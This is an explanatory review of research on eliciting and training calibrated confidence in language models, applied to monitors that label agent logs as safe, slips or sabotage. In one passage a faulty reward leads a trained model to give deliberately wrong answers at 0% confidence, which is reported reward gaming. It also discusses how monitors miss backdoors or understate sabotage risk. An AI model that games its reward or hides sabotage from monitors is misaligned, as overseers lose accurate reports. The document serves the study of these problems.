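An evaluator can estimate confidence from agreement among samples, without asking the model to state a probability. The evaluator asks the same question several times, groups answers with the same meaning, and takes the share of the largest group as the confidence. Alternative answers also get a share, but only if they appear in the samples. An answer that the model gives 9% of the time has a 39% chance of being missing from ten samples, and one that it gives 1% of the time has a 90% chance.

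The last two methods ask for alternatives directly. With *top-k* prompting, the model writes k guesses and a probability for each, but the probabilities may add up to more than 100%. With a full written distribution, the model lists every plausible answer with its probability, adds "none of the above" if the question is open-ended, and makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

| Method | Do the alternatives get a probability? |
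|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Yes, if each answer is a single token |
| P(True) | Only as one lump |
| Written percentage | No |
| Agreement among samples | Only those that appear in the samples |
| Top-k guesses | Only the k guesses |
| Full written distribution | Yes, with the unlisted ones under "none of the above" |

### Early results, and what has changed

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues reported that language models could give well-calibrated P(True) scores for their own answers. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on human feedback were often better calibrated in their written percentages than in their token probabilities. They also tried asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), this lowered the ECE on two question sets and raised it on a third. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that most written confidences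 were multiples of five between 80% and 100%.

P(True) has held up worst over time. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses to scientific and mathematical questions from up to 20 open models. Many models gave P(True) scores close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. Müller and colleagues link this to *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because it tends to push nearly all the probability onto one label. Temperature scaling can't fix this, since the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, differ by developer. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 consider several options as they reason and keep their label probabilities spread out, whereas gpt-oss and Magistral settle on one option early.

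Some models now give finer-grained written percentages. In one question set, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. The Denver forecasters had nearly the same task with temperature. Ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 61%. The reasoning models' confidence also followed the true probability much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

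However, the models' confidence still changes too little with difficulty. When the guess had to be within one year, their average stated confidence was 34%, but the true probability was 10%. When it had to be within twenty years, the figures were 81% and 92%. An average over easy and hard questions can therefore look acceptable even when the models are badly overconfident on the hard ones, where a reviewer most needs a warning.

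In more recent studies, how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones varies widely between tasks. One measure of this is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell them apart. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its stated chances had an AUROC of 0.714 on the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, which is fair for unsolved research problems. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested a much narrower task, guessing which answer a seventeen-year-old wrote, and found that the stated confidence of five out of six frontier models carried no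 useful signal about correctness. The models differed reliably in their average confidence, so the stated number mostly indicated which model had written it.

Calibration also depends on the language of the questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared written confidence with token probabilities for seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages. The ECE was 0.561 for written confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, whereas in English the two were about equal. A company that validates a monitor on English logs therefore learns little about how well calibrated its confidence is on Hausa or Zulu logs.

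In mathematics, *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 35% for the written confidence of eight open models, and 33% to 42% for scores based on the token probabilities of the whole solution. The absolute size of these figures is hard to interpret. One model has an ECE of 34.7% on a test where it is right 80% of the time, but overconfidence alone could produce at most 20% there. The figures must either include a good deal of underconfidence or come from a sample with a different share of right answers. They are safer for comparing methods. A cruder signal, the number of tokens at which two models strongly disagree about what comes next, did better, with an ECE of 13%.

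### Asking for the alternatives improves the top number

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) reports the most thorough test of written distributions. On three multiple-choice tests and two sets of open questions, it compares one written number, two guesses with a probability each, and a full distribution. It always scores only the answer with the highest probability. The table gives the ECE for the three methods in that order.

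| Model | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 → 0.178 → 0.136 | 0.277 → 0.186 → 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 → 0.195 → 0.143 | 0.285 → 0.242 → 0.094 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.313 → 0.302 → 0.171 | 0.519 → 0.477 → 0.274 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425 → 0.393 → 0.202 | 0.630 → 0.570 → 0.331 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on multiple choice stayed between 71% and 72%, so the gain didn't come from better answers. These models are now more than a year old. The newer GPT-5-mini started with a lower error, and its average error over all five tests still fell from 0.154 to 0.143 to 0.104.

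Results on individual tests suggest that a large part of the method's effect is to lower the confidence of overconfident models. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist medical questions that GPT-4.1 answers correctly about 40% of the time, the model's ECE fell from 0.564 to 0.290. On the easier medical test MedQA, where it is right 94% of the time, its ECE rose from 0.053 to 0.073, and three of the other five models without long reasoning also did worse with a full distribution than with one number. But the ranking of answers improved too, which a uniform reduction in confidence can't achieve. GPT-4.1's AUROC on multiple choice rose from 0.648 with one number to 0.734 with two guesses and 0.760 with the full distribution.

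Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table again shows the ECE.

| Version | GPT-4.1, multiple choice | GPT-4.1, open | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | Qwen3-4B, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.136 | 0.100 | 0.202 | 0.331 |
| Without "none of the above" | – | 0.126 | – | 0.501 |
| Entries need not sum to one | 0.223 | 0.175 | 0.391 | 0.435 |
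| Evaluator rescales those entries to sum to one | 0.109 | 0.125 | 0.145 | 0.302 |

Without a "none of the above" entry, a model has to divide all its probability among the answers it generated, which worsens the small model's results most. For a monitor, this entry would be a useful warning of unforeseen problems, although a 15% probability on it doesn't show whether the missing answers are dangerous.

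The requirement to sum to one matters even more. Rescaling the numbers afterwards does not reliably replace it. The advantage of rescaling on multiple choice comes entirely from MedXpertQA, where GPT-4.1 gives similar scores to many answers and rescaling lowers a top score that was far too high. On the other two tests, rescaling raised GPT-4.1's ECE. It also made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in all four columns.

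Wang and colleagues trained three small models with a reward for correct answers minus the squared error of the stated confidence, and gave the lowest reward to any distribution that didn't sum to one. After training, the full distribution still had the lowest ECE for all three models. For Qwen3-4B, the three methods ended at 0.318, 0.261 and 0.180 on multiple choice and at 0.254, 0.153 and 0.093 on open questions. On multiple choice, the untrained model with a full distribution (0.202) was better calibrated than the trained model with one number. A longer prompt with detailed advice about uncertainty did not produce a similar gain.

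Training carried over unevenly to new subjects. After training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the full distribution had an ECE of 0.029 on new questions of that kind. On clinical cases, its ECE fell from 0.340 to 0.156. After training on the clinical cases instead, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.244.

The method hurt performance on competition mathematics. Asking Qwen3-4B for a full distribution instead of one number raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305 and lowered its accuracy from 73% to 67%. A model that calculates a single result has no natural list of rival answers, and making one up seems to distract it. Training removed most of the damage.

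Others have found similar benefits and drawbacks. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text, using four models and four datasets. No method was always best, but those that compare candidate answers generally did well. Jhang asked models how likely a statement was before and after they read a new piece of evidence. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made answers at the extremes of the scale less common in all 15 set-ups. In most set-ups, however, the probabilities also moved less in response to the evidence, by up to 14 points.

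### Scoring the whole written list

All these results concern the chosen answer. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also score the complete distribution for Qwen3-4B, but not for GPT-4.1, using Brier's original formula, which runs from 0 to 2. The scores are 0.387 on MedQA, 0.452 on MMLU-Pro (a broad test with up to ten options per question), and 1.190 on MedXpertQA.

For comparison, suppose a forecaster knows nothing and gives each of k options a probability of 1/k. The true answer contributes (1 − 1/k)² to the score, and the other k − 1 options contribute 1/k² each, so the total is

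(1 − 1/k)² + (k − 1)/k² = 1 − 1/k

An even spread scores 0.75 with four options and 0.90 with ten, and its score always lies between 0.5 and 1. The lists for MedQA and MMLU-Pro are therefore better than an even spread, and those for MedXpertQA are worse, however many options the questions have.

The last result also rules out full calibration. A fully calibrated list has an expected score of 1 minus the sum of its squared entries, and that sum is at least 1/k. So calibrated lists can't score worse than an even spread in the long run, even if the model has no information about the subject.

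The squared error can be divided between the chosen answer and the alternatives. On MedXpertQA, the chosen answer's error averaged 0.395, which leaves 0.795 for all the alternatives. Qwen3-4B was right 17% of the time, and its ECE of 0.472 implies an average confidence of about 64% if nearly all the error was overconfidence. Keeping that confidence and dividing the remaining 36% evenly among nine other options would have given the alternatives an error of roughly 0.78, and with fewer options the error would have been even lower. On MMLU-Pro, the model's error for the alternatives and the error from an even split are both about 0.28. These are rough calculations from averages, but they suggest that the model's numbers for the alternatives were about as accurate as an even split. Asking for them still improved the confidence reported for the chosen answer.

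An example from Wang and colleagues helps explain this. A model answers a question with nine options and quickly settles on 0.60 for its favourite and 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for three others. It tries 0.05 for each of the remaining five, but the total is 1.15, so it cuts each of them to 0.02. If one of those five had been sabotage, its stated risk would have fallen by more than half only to make the total 1.

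Training with a reward that depended only on the chosen answer didn't solve the problem either. The score on MedXpertQA improved to 1.124, which is still worse than an even spread.

### Showing the model its options

Evaluators can also supply the alternatives themselves. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked six models 4,326 short factual questions, first with no options and then with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037, and the smaller Llama 3 8B's fell from 0.810 to 0.361.

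Showing the options also made the questions much easier, which can reduce measured overconfidence by itself. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and Llama's from 5% to 44%. An accuracy of 35% and an ECE of 0.450 imply that GPT-4o's average confidence was about 80%. If it had kept that confidence when shown the options, the gap between its confidence and accuracy would have shrunk to about 7 points without any improvement in its judgement. The same calculation for Llama gives a gap of about 42 points, compared with a measured ECE of 36 points. Higher accuracy can therefore account for most of the improvement in both models.

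The options also always included the correct answer. A monitor that chooses among "safe", "slip" and "sabotage" is sure to have the correct answer available only if those labels cover everything an agent might do. A low ECE on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence about a monitor that must identify what might have gone wrong without a list of options.

### Calibration over meanings

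Agreement among samples has the best theoretical support of the six methods, at least for *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, used another language model to reduce each answer to its core meaning, and took the share of answers with the most common meaning as the confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be calibrated.

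Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning on many questions, and that meaning is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from that meaning would improve the model's text predictions, so training should already have made this correction if it is easy to learn. To make it, the model must be able to predict from the first token how likely it is to end up with each meaning, but it doesn't need to identify the correct one.

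This argument also predicts that calibration should fail in two cases. A model that reasons step by step can't predict at the start where its reasoning will lead, so it can't make the correction then. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning rewards good responses and no longer rewards accurate text prediction, so the argument doesn't apply. In the experiments, step-by-step reasoning and instruction tuning both broke calibration. The systems that companies deploy as monitors usually have both.

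Müller and colleagues are more hopeful. In their tests on long scientific answers, agreement among ten samples was the only method that worked, and it worked for both instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, for two reasons. On multiple-choice questions, they had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect and measured agreement on those judgements, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement on a single answer. They also summarise calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, alongside plots and ECE values. Correlation can miss consistent overconfidence, because a model whose accuracy is always 20 points below its confidence still has a perfect correlation.

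Neither study tests the shares of the less common answers. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theory to full calibration, but their main experiments check only the top meaning. Agreement among samples also can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. If a monitor overlooks the same kind of backdoor in all ten samples, the result is "safe" with 100% agreement.

### Probabilities from separate questions

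A company could skip the list and ask directly how likely sabotage is. If it also asks about slips and about safety, each in a new conversation, the answers may be inconsistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) explains the problem with a bet. Someone who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.1 in total for two tickets, of which exactly one will pay out 1, and so will lose 0.1 whatever happens.

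Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that language models often broke the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors. The strongest current models mostly avoid these errors on simple questions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them a harder test. Suppose a claim comes from a source that may be careful or careless. A model might assign a probability of 0.7 to the source being careful, and a probability to the claim of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Its overall probability for the claim should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the claim with the calculated one.

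For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. These were equivalent to about 7 to 9 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. More reasoning didn't help. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used nearly 17,000. All seven models passed almost every simple check, such as whether the probabilities of "careful" and "careless" add up to one.

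Such checks are less reassuring for other kinds of systems and questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls incoherence "the rule rather than the exception" when forecasting systems based on language models estimate related events one at a time. For instance, an event can get a higher probability than another event that it implies. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) gives an example with 50 detailed labels in six broad categories, where the probability of a category differs from the sum of the probabilities of its labels. So a company that adds up the risks of several kinds of sabotage may get a different total from one that asks about sabotage as a whole. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) passes on a warning from the developer of Jev, a model built for such decisions, that probabilities from multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions need not agree, because the former are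 relative to the options on offer and the latter are absolute.

Asking a model about the possibilities together is a simple way to make its probabilities more consistent. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) had a Gemma model estimate the probabilities of dice-roll outcomes. When the model saw an event and its opposite in the same prompt and reasoned before answering, the two probabilities almost always summed to one and were more accurate than those from separate prompts.

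*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) also uses this incoherence to correct the model's confidence. The model produces rival answers and rates its confidence in each one separately. Models often give high confidence to these rivals too, even though only one answer can be right. The method divides the confidence in the chosen answer by the total confidence across all the answers, giving less weight to rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the chosen answer. If the chosen answer gets 0.9 and two fully distinct rivals get 0.8 and 0.3, the corrected confidence is 0.9 / 2.0 = 0.45. The method then averages this with the agreement among samples to get the final score. Here again, the alternatives are used to correct the confidence in the chosen answer, and their own confidences are not calibrated.

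Checking coherence is useful because it requires no labelled cases. In Potash's tests, when a model's direct answers clearly conflicted with its other answers, they were on average two to five times as far from the truth as when they agreed. But passing the check is weak evidence about a particular danger, since a perfectly coherent list can still greatly understate the risk of sabotage.

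## Experiments in training language models to report confidence

Unlike prompting, training changes the model, so it can change how the model arrives at a stated confidence. Developers usually train reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*. The model answers each question many times, a program scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

### When only correct answers earn a reward

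Training on questions with a known answer usually gives a correct response a score of 1 and anything else 0. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing right, a guess has an expected score of 0.05 and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model does better by guessing. Its stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so the training doesn't reward it for reporting that confidence accurately.

This score also concentrates the model on one answer. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and the model gives A in a share s of its responses. Its expected score is

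0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

which is highest when s is 1. The model should therefore always answer A, although B is right three times in ten. Agreement among samples would then suggest 100% confidence when the right figure is 70%. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, drew 30 responses to each medical question from a model trained in this way and found only about four different diagnoses on average.

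### Subtracting the squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write a confidence q after its answer and used the reward

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81.

Suppose the answer is correct with probability p. The expected reward is p minus the expected squared error, which is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the proof for rain forecasts. Hence

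expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence to report is q = p, because the squared error is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing its most likely answer. If three answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being correct, reporting those probabilities gives expected rewards of 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01.

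A model that maximised this reward would be top-label calibrated, because the best confidence is p on every question and errors for one answer can't offset errors for another. But the reward has no term for the model's confidence in the alternatives. A monitor that correctly reports "safe" with 90% confidence has an expected reward of 0.81 whether the other 10% is nearly all slips or nearly all sabotage. The training improves the confidence in an alternative only when the model gives it as its answer, and it makes the model give such answers less often.

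Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed some of the necessary evidence, and separately on mathematics. The table gives accuracy and ECE. The last row shows results for the HotpotQA-trained models on six datasets they were not trained on.

| Test | Before training | Correctness reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
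| HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. It also made confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, which lowering every confidence by the same amount would not have done. The AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the correctness reward. Most of the benefit came from the reward itself. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the calibration-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

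The improvement is less impressive elsewhere. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is too high for a monitor that has to handle new kinds of logs. When the team trained the newer Qwen3-8B, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.36 when trained with the correctness reward.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences in rival answers were consistent. They sampled many responses to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but higher on other datasets, where the model could still be highly confident in contradictory answers.

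### Rewards that encourage deliberate mistakes

The correctness term is essential. With the squared error alone, the expected reward for an honest report is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum, zero, when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model can then get a perfect score by giving a useless answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried this reward, the model did so, and its accuracy fell to zero while its ECE was a perfect 0.00. Lu and colleagues solve the same problem by correcting the squared error of the chosen answer. For a single case, the corrected error equals 1 minus Damani's reward.

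Another solution is to train only the confidence, not the answer. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a medical agent with an earlier reward by Stangel and colleagues, which treats the confidence as a bet on the answer. High confidence earns a large reward if the answer is right and a large penalty if it is wrong. Damani and colleagues tested a squared-error reward that affected only the text after the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62%, with an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA.

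Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from deliberate mistakes. Let a right answer with confidence q earn f(q) and a wrong one g(q), and suppose honesty is the best policy. An honest model then expects

W(p) = p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p)

As p rises, W changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), because small changes in the report around its best value make no difference. The model therefore has a reason to prefer likelier answers only if a right answer scores at least as high as a wrong one at every confidence level.

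Damani's reward meets this condition, since f(q) − g(q) = 2q. Counting the squared error twice violates it. The honest model's expected reward is then 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p, the chance that its best answer is correct, is below one half. On those questions, the model gets a higher reward, zero, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different rewards on HotpotQA questions with missing evidence. The table shows its accuracy.

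| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Damani's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared error counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the faulty reward, the model lost more than half its accuracy on hard questions but only about a sixth on easy ones, as the theory predicts. The effect varied widely between datasets, from no harm on one collection of mathematics problems to almost zero accuracy on another.

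Tan and colleagues also show how a developer can choose which errors in confidence to penalise most. They start from a quiz with a threshold t, in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering pays only if the chance of being right is above t. A confidence of q can be read as an instruction to answer in every quiz with a threshold below q. Mixing quizzes with weights w(t) gives the rewards

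f(q) = ∫ w(t) dt and g(q) = −∫ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

with both integrals running from 0 to q. Every reward that is safe from deliberate mistakes has this form, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) = −q², which is Damani's reward.

Other weights penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. In experiments with three small models, the trained models mostly erred in the direction the weights penalised less. The code-review company, which accepts changes without review only above a confidence of 0.94, could use weights that emphasise thresholds near that value. But the weights depend only on the threshold, so at a given confidence, a wrong "safe" verdict receives the same penalty whether it missed a typing error or a backdoor.

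### Rewarding several answers at once

Puri and colleagues extended the reward to alternative answers. They trained Qwen3-8B to reason once and then give three different answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. A response can also earn a reward for following the required format. On questions with only one correct answer, it loses that format reward if its confidences add up to more than 1.

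The experiments covered three tasks: medical diagnosis, where several diagnoses can count as correct; HotpotQA questions with missing evidence; and short programming problems. In the table, the first number in each pair is for a model trained with Damani's reward to give one answer, and the second is for the model trained to give three. To compare sets of answers, the researchers sampled the one-answer model three times.

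| Task | Average number correct per set | First-answer accuracy | First-answer ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.55 → 0.43 | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| Missing evidence | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.13 → 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.53 → 0.37 |

In diagnosis, the longer list included more correct answers, but the first answer was right less often. One possible reason is that the reward for a correct answer is the same in any position, so training gives the model little reason to put the best one first. The first answer did not become less accurate in the other two tasks. Listing three diagnoses took 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for three separate responses.

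The calibration results also differ by task. In diagnosis, the ECE was 0.01 for the first answer, 0.04 for all three confidences pooled, and 0.02 for the stated chance that at least one listed answer was correct. The corresponding ECEs for a model trained to list three answers without any reward for calibration were 0.16, 0.10 and 0.13. Training can therefore calibrate confidence in the listed alternatives, at least on average, without worsening calibration for the first answer.

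The same method failed on questions with missing evidence. The ECE was 0.31 for the first answer, 0.21 for the pooled confidences and 0.44 for the chance that the list contained the right answer. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. Training didn't correct this. A monitor that did the same would divide all its probability among the explanations it listed, leaving none for an unforeseen danger.

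The pooled check also puts all the 10% reports in one group, whether they refer to bronchitis or tuberculosis, so errors for different diagnoses can cancel out, as they can in ordinary ECE.

The model may leave dangerous alternatives off its list. A listed answer with probability p adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward when the model reports its confidence honestly. This amount increases with p, so the list with the highest expected reward contains the three most likely answers, however serious the others are. In one of the paper's examples, a man is coughing up blood and has chest pain and a fever. The model listed a pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) at 0.45, pneumonia at 0.35 and tuberculosis at 0.20. The dataset's reference list included pneumonia and tuberculosis, but also a possible heart attack and a lung tumour, to which the model gave no probability.

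### Multiple-choice tasks and content moderation

When the possible answers are fixed, a model already computes a probability for each one, so developers can train all of these probabilities directly. *Supervised fine-tuning* shows the model the correct option and increases the probability the model assigns to it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, even when the model assigns a higher probability to another option.

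Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, applied this to four models that had become overconfident through training on human preferences. They fine-tuned each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and compared the result with temperature scaling, which leaves the answers unchanged. They measured the usual confidence ECE and a class-wise ECE, which covers the probabilities of all four options. The table shows results on new questions from the same datasets, with the value for temperature scaling first and fine-tuning second.

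| Model | Confidence ECE | Class-wise ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.113, 0.024 | 0.034, 0.058 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.060, 0.038 | 0.049, 0.058 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.067, 0.054 | 0.036, 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.080, 0.065 | 0.040, 0.071 |

For all four models, fine-tuning gave better confidence ECE but temperature scaling gave better class-wise ECE. An evaluator who measured only the chosen answer would have picked the method with worse-calibrated probabilities across all options. On a dataset from outside the training data, neither method was consistently better on either measure. The classes are only the letters A to D, so the class-wise result doesn't show how well either method would estimate the risk of a particular danger.

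Xiao and colleagues tested a second version that trains for higher accuracy and adds a penalty for miscalibration. The penalty pulls the highest probability towards the measured accuracy of similar answers. For the other options, however, it uses targets calculated from the model's existing probabilities, without measuring how often those options are correct.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared training methods on tasks that included labelling prompts as safe or unsafe. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen3-8B an accuracy of 88.1% and an ECE of 3.9%. Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward gave it an accuracy of 88.8% and an ECE of 10.7%.

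The team traced this overconfidence to the reasoning that comes before the verdict. They sampled 64 responses to each question from the untrained models, and the final label had a probability above 0.99 in about 95% or more of them. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another case that led to the opposite label, the model switched its verdict at least 92% of the time, again with a probability close to 1. The label's probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a verdict, and is a poor indicator of whether the verdict is correct. Rewarding better-calibrated responses can't fix this when the model hardly ever produces any.

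Yaldiz and colleagues therefore trained the label's probability separately. The target was 100% for the chosen label after a correct response and an equal probability for every label after a wrong one. The ECE on the moderation data fell to 7.1%, and accuracy was 88.5%.

This target can't produce calibrated probabilities for the alternatives. If the chosen label is right with probability p and there are k labels, the average target is p + (1 − p)/k for the chosen label and (1 − p)/k for each other label. Suppose a monitor chooses "safe" on logs that are 70% safe, 29% slips and 1% sabotage. The average target is then 80% safe, 10% slip and 10% sabotage. The monitor would be overconfident in "safe" and would give slips and sabotage the same probability, whatever their true rates.

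### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, had already proposed a reward that covers the alternatives to the chosen answer. They consider a person who reads a text and later has to answer a related question, such as a doctor who reads a case report and then estimates the probability of each possible diagnosis. The model is *linguistically calibrated* for that reader if its texts lead the reader to make calibrated forecasts. The definition has separate versions for full, class-wise and confidence calibration.

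The training has two steps:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on a topic, and another language model summarises them, stating a confidence for each claim according to how often it appeared. The first model then learns to write such summaries.
2. A simulated reader uses the model's paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer.

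The reward depends on an alternative's probability whenever that alternative is true. For example, if 90% of logs are safe, 1% contain slips and 9% contain sabotage, the average loss is about 0.36 when the text leads the reader to those probabilities, and about 0.53 when the reader swaps the probabilities of slip and sabotage. Damani's reward would be the same in both cases. The model also can't gain by naming an answer it knows to be wrong, because the reward doesn't depend on which answer the text names.

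Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. Compared with a version trained only for factual accuracy, its texts led both human and simulated readers to much better calibrated forecasts and were at least as accurate. The improvement carried over to science questions and to biographies, where the team checked the confidence of each claim separately. In the question-answering tests, they calculated the ECE only from the answer the reader thought most likely. These tests therefore don't show whether the probabilities of the other answers were right, although the model was trained on the reader's whole forecast.

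### Giving dangerous errors more weight

The models in these experiments have at most about 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are trivia, mathematics, medical diagnosis or multiple choice. None of the rewards gives extra weight to a dangerous alternative. Even the reward used by Puri and colleagues, which covers several answers, penalizes a missed heart attack no more than a missed case of bronchitis. Wang and colleagues asked for a full distribution but rewarded only the chosen answer.

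Weighting the answers would not make dishonesty pay. A developer could score the whole list with

Σ w(l) × (p(l) − y(l))²

where w(l) is larger for more dangerous answers. The true probabilities minimise the expected value of each term separately, so they remain the best report for any positive weights. Swapping 9% sabotage and 1% slips adds 0.0128 to the average score with equal weights, but 0.0704 if sabotage has a weight of 10. The weights would matter most for a small model that can't estimate every probability well, because they determine which errors the training reduces first.

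Training with such a reward would still require examples of the danger. If 1% of 3,000 training logs contain sabotage, the model has only 30 examples of sabotage to learn from, and weighting them heavily makes the result depend more on those 30.

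## Experiments on agents that act on their own confidence

An AI agent that spends money or changes files has to decide whether to take on a task, so it needs to forecast whether it will succeed. That forecast is its confidence report, and we can judge it by the decisions that follow from it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest being GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

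In the first experiment, each model read 1,140 short Python programming tasks and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of solving each one. It attempted the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers used models without hidden reasoning, or switched the reasoning off, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before stating its confidence.

Every model overestimated its success rate. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most models gave slightly higher chances of success to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. Only the Claude models got better at telling these tasks apart as general ability rose, and most of them were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

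### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, a model received nine offers in a row, each for a programming task that would earn it $1 if its code worked and lose it $1 if the code failed. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. Earlier offers and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

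Every tested model had previously solved the same half of the tasks and failed the other half. Nine offers allow 2⁹ = 512 orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and each model went through every order once. (GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out later and got a slightly adjusted set.) An agent earns nothing on average if it accepts every offer or declines every offer, and 50 cents per offer if it always knows which tasks it will solve. With a chance of success p, accepting earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so an agent that wants the highest average profit should accept whenever p is above 50%.

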